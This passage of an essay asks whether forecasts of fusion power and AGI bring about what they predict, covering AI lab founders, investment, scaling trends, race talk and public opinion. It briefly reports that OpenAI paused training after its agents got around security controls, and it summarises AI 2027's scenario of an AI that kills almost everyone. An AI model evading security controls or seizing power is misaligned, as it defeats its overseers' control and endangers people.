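Lack of money doesn't fully explain the delays in fusion research. In 1979, after several years of rapid budget growth, GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported that earlier predictions of breakeven had been "overly optimistic". Breakeven is the point at which fusion releases as much energy as it takes to start the reaction. Problems with some designs had forced researchers to switch to others, and the predicted dates had slipped.

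Machines that governments did pay for also fell short. In the early 1980s, Congress expected that the large American tokamak then under construction might reach breakeven. By the end of the 1990s, the highest fusion output from any large tokamak was about 0.6 times the heating power, and a power plant needs more than ten times. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel, had generous funding from the nuclear weapons budget. Dean reported in 2004 that the plan was to ignite a pellet around 2010, but the facility didn't do so until 2022.

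The 1976 plan allowed for such trouble. Assuming aggressive funding throughout, it put the demonstration tokamak in 1995 if the physics went well and 2005 if it went badly. The planners thus estimated that problems with the physics could delay the machine by ten years, while choosing the moderate plan over maximum effort could delay it by about fifteen. Ten years was probably too small an allowance, given how late the funded machines have been. Full funding would very likely have brought fusion power closer than it is now, but a working plant in 1998 seems unlikely.

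In 2026 fusion still doesn't supply commercial electricity. Shankland (2026), writing for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, says that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy. That machine is the National Ignition Facility, and "net" counts only the laser light that reaches the target as input. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that the output was about 1% of the input when the energy used to make the laser beams is included.

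The largest tokamak, the international ITER project in France, is now due to start operating in 2034, about 18 years later than first planned. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in October 2026 that engineers had found cracks in the cooling pipes and had to replace about 23 kilometres of them. The last section of ITER's vacuum vessel arrived the same month, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24 reports that ITER is due to start using deuterium and tritium, the fuel that most power plant designs need, in 2039.

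Private companies are promising much earlier dates. Commonwealth plans to start its SPARC machine in 2027, according to an article quoted in Brothers Judd Blog's *The Future Always Happens Faster Than You Expect* (2026). Helion says it will supply electricity to Microsoft by 2028, but TechSpot is skeptical of that plan in *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Banks (2026) reported in *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* that about 70% of fusion companies still expect the private industry to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s.

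### Hype and disappointment

In a 2006 review, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente described expectations as something that researchers and companies use to attract money, attention and allies. Modest promises attract less support, so researchers and companies have a reason to exaggerate. When the results fall short, funders may withdraw from the whole field, including the parts that were making good progress.

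Donald MacKenzie, who also wrote about Moore's law, observed that people who develop a technology know its problems, while managers and funders a little further from the work tend to be more confident in it. A minister can therefore end up presenting a laboratory's cautious estimate as a firm date.

A bold forecast could delay the technology it predicts if disappointed funders then cut support for long enough. Suppose a machine needs 100 units of work, and steady funding pays for 5 units a year, so it takes 20 years. A forecast raises this to 8 units a year for five years, after which funders cut it to 2. If the slump lasts five years before funding returns to normal, the machine still takes 20 years. If the slump lasts ten years, the machine takes 23. This calculation ignores the loss of experienced people, who may not come back.

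The history of neural networks is perhaps the best evidence for such a delay. In 1958, after a demonstration by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected his machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple networks of this type had severe limits, and for more than a decade few funders were interested. A good method for training larger networks existed in the 1970s but became widely known only in 1986. Much of modern AI grew out of this work, so the lack of interest may have delayed the field, though perhaps by only a few years, because the computers of the 1970s were far too slow to train a large network.

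Fusion fits the theory less well. When officials told Congress in 1974 that a demonstration plant would come in the late 1990s instead of the mid-1990s, the responsible committee authorized more money. In 1976 the expected date slipped again, to between 2005 and 2010. The committee called this "unacceptable" and again added funds. But support fell in the 1980s, when the estimate for practical fusion power became 40 to 50 years. The larger delay may be part of the reason, but oil had also become cheaper. Government funding for fusion fits fairly well with a 1972 remark by the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich, quoted by Fumento (2017) in *State of the Union*, that "Fusion will be ready when society needs it".

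Investors have kept funding fusion despite its long record of missed dates. Private funding rose from just over $1 billion in 2016–2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2021–2025, according to *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum* (Jacobs). The fusion company Commonwealth builds its magnets with high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance at higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. These materials were hyped in 1987, when newspapers promised floating trains and perfect power lines. Most of that didn't happen, but enough people kept working on the materials that Commonwealth could use them thirty years later.

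Studies of other technologies also had mixed results. Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard found in 2010 that much of the work on fuel cells for heating and powering buildings continued after the press lost interest. Van Lente and two colleagues found in 2013 that hype about internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors rose and fell in quite different ways. A field sometimes loses funding because of disappointment, but the evidence that disappointment usually delays a technology overall is weak. To measure the delay, researchers would need to know how much money the field would have received if nobody had exaggerated, and no one has a good way to estimate that.

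### When more effort helps

The United States built an atomic bomb within about three years of deciding to, while fusion power is still unfinished after more than seventy years of work. Both had enthusiastic physicists and government support. Fusion never received nearly as high a priority, but it was also a different kind of problem. By the end of 1942, the bomb's designers knew that a nuclear chain reaction worked. Their biggest remaining problem was producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and they could work on it by building several kinds of plant at once without knowing which would succeed.

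Fusion researchers usually have to learn from one machine before they can design the next. The 1976 plan called for three large tokamaks before the demonstration plant, and would have taken about 14 years even with maximum effort. Early AI researchers were in a worse position because they had to wait for the chip industry to make the faster computers they needed.

In the earlier example of a machine 20 years away, 20% more effort saved only 1.7 years because half of the work couldn't go faster. If all of it could, the extra effort would save 3.3 years. If the whole project were waiting for somebody else's invention, the extra effort would save no time. So the same belief, producing the same effort, can have a response slope well above zero for one technology and close to zero for another.

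People often can't tell which kind of problem they have until they've spent the money. In 1942, German and American officials were considering much the same physics. The Germans decided that an atomic bomb would take too long to matter in the war. The Americans thought one might be ready in time, and they were right partly because they paid for so many ways of making it at once.

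## How belief in advanced AI has moved people and money

In 2010 hardly anyone would pay to find out whether AGI was more like the atomic bomb, which arrived quickly once a government funded it, or more like fusion power, which still isn't commercially available after decades of funding. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought, got most of its first money from an investor who was afraid that the singularity would come too late.

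### The founders of DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had already been forecasting AGI for ten years. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as his average estimate. He gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

His argument started from computing power. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020, and one did so in 2022. He had also read that graphics cards, made mainly for video games, could train one kind of neural network about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He guessed that neural networks and related methods would be good enough within ten years.

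Other experts looked at similar facts and disagreed. One of Legg's readers replied that Josh Tenenbaum, who knew a lot about AI and neuroscience, disagreed strongly with the estimates. Legg said that most AGI researchers he knew left AGI out of their papers for fear of being labelled cranks. Vinge's argument about competition works only if people who look at the technology form much the same belief. In 2009 they didn't, so it took people with an unusual belief to start an AGI laboratory.

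Legg has hardly changed his date since. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the date is now for a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

Another of DeepMind's founders, the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis, spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, the talk was an excuse to meet Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel had said at the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Thiel and his firm provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

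Each step from belief to action is unusually well documented in DeepMind's case. People who expected a singularity held a conference about it, Hassabis got to Thiel through the conference, and Thiel paid for the laboratory. Thiel may simply have expected a profit. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for at least $600 million, his fund owned about 27% of the shares, more than Hassabis did, according to figures in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. But few investors in 2010 saw AI as a way to make money, and the founders were openly proposing to build AGI.

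Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind followed directly from a new belief. Musk told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, that he planned to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that danger, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

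On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In another message published by Tech Emails, Altman proposed "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. Altman, Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015.

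Musk later gave two accounts of his motives. He testified in 2026 that Google back then had all the money, computers and talent for AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He also traced OpenAI's founding to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines, according to Fortune (2026). Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, so he had a reason to emphasize fear for humanity over rivalry with Google. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed his claims. Altman's email is better evidence, because he wrote it seven years before ChatGPT and wasn't trying to persuade a court.

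Altman assumed, as Vinge had, that somebody would build AGI whatever he did. On that view, a new laboratory would change who built it but have little effect on when. But a new laboratory also hires researchers, raises money and gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Metz and colleagues describe how Google rushed to release its own chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. So people who thought they couldn't prevent AGI may have brought it closer by acting on that belief.

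A group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic attributes its founding to a belief that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and could start to arrive in the coming decade, and to doubt that this would go well. Metz and colleagues report that Dario Amodei and others thought a deal with Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial, and that they left after failing to push Altman out. That dispute explains their departure, while the forecast helps explain why they then started another laboratory of the same kind.

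### How much later without the believers

Much of what these laboratories needed would have existed without them. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto trained a neural network, AlexNet, that recognized objects in photographs far better than earlier programs had. They trained it on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom at his parents' house, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Video game players had paid for the chips to be developed, and academic researchers had collected and labelled the training photographs.

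Large companies noticed immediately. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three researchers $12 million, so Hinton held an auction. DeepMind dropped out early, Microsoft dropped out at about $37 million, and Google won at $44 million while the bids were still rising. Google, Microsoft and Baidu could all use image recognition in existing products, so they didn't need to believe in AGI to bid. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, in a paper about translation.

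People who believed in AGI played a larger part in funding very large language models before anyone had a product to sell. The value of doing so was far from obvious. In early 2022, two years after OpenAI released GPT-3, Bill Gates told Altman that he doubted such models could work. That August, Gates watched GPT-4 get 59 of 60 questions right on an advanced biology test. Other companies might have waited longer for evidence like this if OpenAI hadn't produced it. But by then Google had trained its own large language models and had an unreleased chatbot.

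DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, about ten years before most experts expected a machine to do so. This may be evidence of a much larger effect, but that gap doesn't measure how much DeepMind sped up progress. The experts could have been wrong about how hard Go was, and Facebook was also building a Go program with neural networks at the time.

Without these founders, systems like ChatGPT would probably have arrived between one and five years later. Nobody has measured this delay, and the range is a judgement based on which parts of these systems already existed. If the founders had expected AGI in 2060 instead of 2028, and this had delayed AGI by three years, the response slope would be about 0.1, similar to the lower estimate for teachers' expectations. Belief in AGI probably had a larger effect on who controls the technology than on when it arrives,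 since OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist without that belief.

### Spending in 2026

The largest technology companies now spend over 300,000 times as much in a year as Thiel put into DeepMind. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. They planned to spend 77% more in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*), and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*).

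Revenue from AI is much smaller but is growing quickly. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*), and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion in late September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). These figures are annualized, meaning that revenue from a recent month or quarter is scaled up to a full year. The two companies' combined revenue was between $105 billion and $135 billion a year on this basis.

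If the new equipment lasts five years and its owners want a return of 10% a year, $725 billion of it has to earn about $191 billion a year beyond the cost of electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't pay that from their current revenue even if they had no other expenses.

The rest of the spending doesn't necessarily depend on a belief in AGI. The four companies also use their computers for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. If revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic doubled once more, it would exceed $191 billion, and it has recently been growing at least that fast. An investor could therefore support much of the 2026 spending because they expect more sales of coding tools, without having an opinion about the singularity. But customers may be buying more partly because the models keep improving, in which case an investor who expects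 more sales is also expecting stronger AI.

Some commitments are harder to justify without expecting AI to become a much bigger business. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annualized revenue was about $20 billion. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion in signed contracts for future services. These contracts are weaker evidence of ordinary demand than they appear, because about 45% of the total was from OpenAI, which can pay only if its sales grow enormously or investors keep giving it money.

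Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in being too slow if superintelligence came early. This reasoning can justify the spending even if he thinks early superintelligence is unlikely. For example, if missing it would cost Meta $2 trillion, a 10% chance that the extra spending will prevent that loss is enough to justify $200 billion.

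Separating the two kinds of spending would require knowing what these companies would buy if they expected AI to stay as it is now. They don't publish such plans, and a manager who privately expects AGI can usually justify the same data centre by pointing to customers on a waiting list. Present sales clearly support a large part of the spending, and expectations of much larger sales support the rest. The published figures don't show how much of the rest depends on belief in AGI.

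### Power and memory chips

Even with money, companies can't immediately buy more computing if the parts don't exist. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company might have chips in storage that it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. A few days earlier, the Korean memory maker SK Hynix said it had already sold everything it would make in 2026.

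When supply is fixed, extra spending mostly raises prices. If equipment prices rise by 20%, a 77% increase in spending buys about 48% more equipment. So the increase in spending overstates how much belief adds to the computing researchers can use.

Electricity is a constraint partly because the new data centres are so large. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, has estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion. At that price, $725 billion would pay for about fifteen more data centres the size of Colossus 2. Each would need as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and building power lines and gas turbines takes years.

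Long-range forecasts may matter most to suppliers such as memory makers. A software company can rent more computers next month if its product sells, so it has little need to predict demand in 2030. A memory maker that approves a factory in 2026 may not sell chips from it until 2028 or 2029, and will need buyers for years after that. Memory makers have good reason to hesitate, because they built too much capacity in past booms and lost heavily when prices collapsed. Computing will be cheaper and more plentiful around 2030 if they believe demand will last and build for it, but if they expect the boom to end, they may build less and could help end it.

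### OpenAI's two deadlines

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI's internal goals were to have an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might totally fail, and that it was telling the public because the potential effects were so large. Unlike most dates in the industry, these were presented as goals from the start.

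On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had achieved the first goal, the intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

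A system that needs help can still count as an intern, so whether OpenAI met its goal depends heavily on the definition. When Altman announced the goal, he didn't give a test that an outsider could apply. OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and decided that it had passed. In the chip industry, by contrast, a customer could put a new memory chip under a microscope and check its dimensions.

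The announcement may have had little effect on the date. OpenAI would have wanted an automated researcher anyway, because it could use one to improve its own products. A deadline can still help, and eleven months is short enough to influence which experiments a team runs this week. Buehler and colleagues' results on long tasks suggest that setting the intern as a goal before the full researcher was sensible. Announcing the goals could also help OpenAI recruit and raise money, or make its competitors hurry.

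OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher will be a better test if the company says in advance what the system must do without help. OpenAI kept that date in its September statement, but has since paused some training after its agents got around security controls. If the pause causes OpenAI to miss the date, that will show that it put another priority ahead of the goal, but little about whether the goal was technically possible.

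### Scaling laws and METR's curve

Some people compare Moore's law to two trends in AI. The first is a set of formulas called scaling laws, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published in 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word. When they increased the computing used for training and used it efficiently, loss fell according to

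L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where L is the loss and C is the amount of computing. Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89.

Spending ten times as much brought only an 11% improvement, but the formula made that improvement predictable. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions make an expensive training run less risky for a company, just as a roadmap made building a new machine less risky for a toolmaker.

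Scaling laws also influenced what companies built. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra computing on larger models, and several companies then trained enormous models on relatively little text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this was a poor use of computing. Their model, Chinchilla, performed better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher using the same amount of computing, with a quarter as many parameters and over four times as much training text. Companies soon began training smaller models on more data. The earlier advice had probably led them to waste some money for two years, so belief in a published trend can also slow an industry down.

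However, a scaling law contains no dates. Like Wright's law, it relates results to an input, and people choose how much of that input to buy. It gives a company a reason to buy more computers but doesn't commit it to having them by 2028. Nvidia's published product plans are much closer to the old chip roadmaps. The company announces new generations of chips two or three years ahead, partly so that customers can arrange land and electricity in time.

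The second trend comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a later correction lowered some of the recent measurements by up to 20%.

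Some evidence suggests that companies use this curve in planning. OpenAI defined its research intern by the length of task it could do. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic predicted that if the trend continues, AI systems might be able in 2027 to do tasks that take a person weeks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, suggests that governments reconsider their plans when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks.

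The evidence that METR's curve sets the pace of progress is much weaker. If companies had been working to a schedule of doubling task length every seven months, progress should have stayed near that rate, as chip makers stayed near their two-year cycle for some time, but it sped up. Doubling every four months makes the tasks 64 times longer over two years, compared with about 11 times for doubling every seven months. A race to beat the published trend, like the one Moore described among chip makers, could have caused the speedup, but so could better training methods and larger budgets. METR also doesn't publish requirements for future years, and no supplier needs to know the task length to have a part ready.

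Test scores also make worse targets than the number of components on a chip, because a model can get better at a test without getting much better at anything else. Sarma and colleagues warn that a measure stops being reliable when people optimize for it. They cite Meta, which submitted one version of its Llama 4 model to a public leaderboard and released a substantially different one. METR's test has also become too easy to be a good target. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so a company aiming for a horizon of several weeks would need another way to check whether it had reached it.

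### Talk of a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", extrapolating from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. He predicted that annual investment in AI could exceed $1 trillion by 2027, and urged the United States to stay ahead of China and protect its laboratories from Chinese spies. He then started an investment fund, which managed over $1.5 billion by August 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. His investors probably believed some of his forecast. However, the fund mostly traded existing shares, and buying shares from other investors pays for few new data centres.

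His investment forecast looks fairly accurate so far, since four companies alone planned to spend $725 billion in 2026. But they were already increasing their spending quickly before he published the forecast.

The idea of a race has also reached government policy. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to train AI systems for research using the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data. His order described a race for global dominance in AI and compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order did not make AGI a goal or provide new money, so its effects are likely to be smaller than the comparison suggests.

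Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages insecurity and makes cooperation harder. They also warned that it could start a real race, in which competitors might neglect safety to get ahead. The fear of a German atomic bomb supports part of their argument, since it helped drive the United States to build the weapon even though Germany wasn't seriously competing for much of that time.

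But people can also conclude that they are in a race by watching a rival. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in China. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It must have started preparing the plan before that match, but perhaps after AlphaGo's victory in Seoul the previous year. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced that the company would pursue artificial superintelligence. American talk of a race may have influenced him, but he could also see what the latest models could do.

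Rivalry between companies has much the same effect as rivalry between countries. Hassabis described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in a talk that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported, and worried about a "race to the bottom". At Google's developer conference in May 2026 he had said, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Semafor that he wanted to be authentic about his thinking, and that by the singularity he meant the present era. A competitor who hears this has a reason to move faster, even if Hassabis would like everyone to slow down. By August other heads of AI companies were saying similar things, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

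Nobody has measured how much talk of a race changed anyone's budget or schedule. A good test would compare companies or countries that could see the same technology but had heard different things about their rivals, and the Second World War is still the closest thing to such a test.

### Arguments that AGI forecasts cause themselves

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of AGI help shape the future they predict. They say optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment or making people complacent. Their main example is Moore's law, which they describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. They do not measure how much any AI forecast changed spending or the timing of development.

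RAND's researchers state that large language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting of their report, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and RAND's researchers are responsible for it. But a language model can easily repeat a common claim about Moore's law from its training data, so the claim's appearance in this report adds little evidence for it.

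Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a more hostile version of the argument in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some vague time in the future. Because nobody can check the promise today, investors can remain excited for much longer than they would with ordinary hype. Venture capitalists benefit because they make money from a few enormous successes and need stories about markets that don't exist yet. Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, similarly describes "AGI" as a tool that helps OpenAI attract investors, customers and staff.

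This could explain why money kept coming when forecasts failed, which Borup and colleagues' account of disappointed funders does not explain. It fits the early years of DeepMind and OpenAI quite well, since neither had a product and both promised something nobody had defined precisely. But Belsunces Gonçalves calls the paper theoretical. It analyses statements by industry leaders and does not compare how investors responded to vague and precise promises. The explanation fits 2026 less well, because OpenAI has given dates that people can check and its customers pay for systems that already work.

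The people who act on short timelines may be a small minority of those who understand the subject. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast in the most recent large survey of AI researchers, from 2023, was that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, and changing the question's wording could shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Enthusiasm among most researchers therefore can't explain the spending. A few dozen founders, executives and investors made the largest decisions, and several of them expected AGI decades sooner than the typical researcher surveyed.

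Sarma and colleagues treat investment as useful evidence about AGI because investors are risking their own money. But many AGI forecasts are themselves based on how quickly investment in computing is growing. If investors read these forecasts and spend more, the next forecast will show AGI arriving sooner, and investors may treat it as new evidence that they were right.

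## Warnings, pauses and the beliefs of the general public

Belief in an early singularity could delay it if the resulting fear slows AI development more than the resulting investment speeds it up. Executives and researchers could slow AI directly, but the general public would mostly have to act through governments, customers and employers.

### What people expect, and when

The public expects some advances in AI much later than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports predictions that three groups made in April and May 2026 about METR's test of software tasks. One group was made up of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The table gives each group's median predictions for the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The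 figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agreed about 2026 but disagreed by up to nine years about when AI would manage the eight-hour task. The public's two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3 in about eight months is one doubling, and at that pace AI would reach eight hours around the end of 2027. Some people may expect progress to slow sharply, but it seems more likely that many have no firm belief about the later date.

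Answers also depend heavily on the question. The same experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, but the definition required AI to beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In 2018, Americans gave a 54% chance that within ten years machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. If that answer reflected their real beliefs, the public has since become much more sceptical, even though ChatGPT was released in the meantime.

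*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) describes a survey sent to a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults in 2024, of whom 1,026 replied. Fewer than a third of respondents expected AI ever to do all types of jobs as well as people, while more than four in five expected it to bring major medical breakthroughs. Respondents also said whether they thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Anyone who expected a controllable superintelligence would have had to answer no, so the answers don't measure how many Swedes expected a singularity.

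### Telling people it will happen soon

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a shorter timeline for AI changes what people want from their government. ScienceBlog reports that they surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read a forecast that AI able to replace workers in many jobs would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that read no forecast.

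In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but didn't meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining. If the four groups were the same size, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations between any two of them. It could have missed a small effect on that support, but probably not a large one.

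However, the forecasts also had little effect on when people expected job losses. Most participants apparently didn't believe what they had read, much as teachers ignored Rosenthal's list of names when they already knew their pupils. So the experiment shows that one forecast from a stranger has little influence on the public, but not what people would do if they came to believe that AGI was two years away. The questions about retraining also don't measure whether people want to slow AI down.

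Many people seem to want government action on AI even without a shorter predicted timeline. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy what they wanted, and recorded whether they signed real petitions on Change.org. Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs was widespread and demand for government intervention was substantial, although most people knew little about the subject. AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue.

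How dangerous people think AI is may affect their views more than when they expect it to arrive. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, in which those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. But the link with perceived risk is a correlation, and a general dislike of new technology could explain both the perceived risk and the wish to slow down.

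Experiments that vary the date people expect seem to be rare, and these ones didn't measure whether anyone changed career or saved less.

### From public belief to the arrival date

Public worry about AI has influenced laws, but so far it has hardly affected the speed of development. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest AI models even though polls found majority support for it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Opponents of the ban talked mostly about children, artists and the rights of states, so the vote is weak evidence of belief in a singularity.

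Local opposition to data centres has had a more visible effect. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. People can object to higher electricity bills whatever they believe about AGI. Developers can also build elsewhere, so the $64 billion overstates the effect on total computing.

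Some evidence suggests that forecasts influence careers. Cherry Sit and colleagues reported in 2020 that about half of 484 British medical students said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. The survey measured intentions, and many of the students may have become radiologists anyway. If enough of them stayed away, hospitals would have fewer radiologists and more reason to buy AI to read their scans. A forecast that machines will take over a job could then help bring that about by discouraging people from training for the job.

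Public beliefs about AI could affect its development by changing how much people save. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expected AI soon to make them either much richer or dead would save less. Lower saving would raise interest rates, which would make data centres more expensive to finance. They concluded from long-term rates that investors as a whole did not expect such AI within about thirty years. Consumers who expect a better chatbot next year have little reason to delay subscribing, because most subscriptions run month to month.

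Finally, people who think the singularity is inevitable may see no point in opposing it. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons found some support for this in a 2012 experiment about lower speed limits. Compared with a control group, people viewed the limits more favourably if they read that the government would definitely introduce them, and less favourably if they read that the change was likely but could still fail. By analogy, a warning that AGI is coming unless somebody stops it should provoke more resistance than a claim that nothing can stop it. But a lower speed limit is a small inconvenience, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a technology that participants thought might kill them.

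The belief that AGI is inevitable could make the public passive, but it can make people who are able to build AGI more active, as it did Altman when he proposed OpenAI. Both responses would bring AGI closer.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems outdo the best human programmers early in 2027, take over AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In one ending, the leading American company races against China, and the company's AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people survive.

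*AI 2027* was a forecast, and its authors said they were trying to make it as accurate as they could. They also said they hoped to start a debate about how to steer towards a better future. They wanted people to believe the forecast and prevent the worst of it. Some of them already thought that 2027 was somewhat too early for a central estimate.

Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the story. Asked in the same interview whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, and worried that China might not pause too. He had taken in both the story's warning about AI and its account of a race with China, and the race gave him a reason not to act on the warning.

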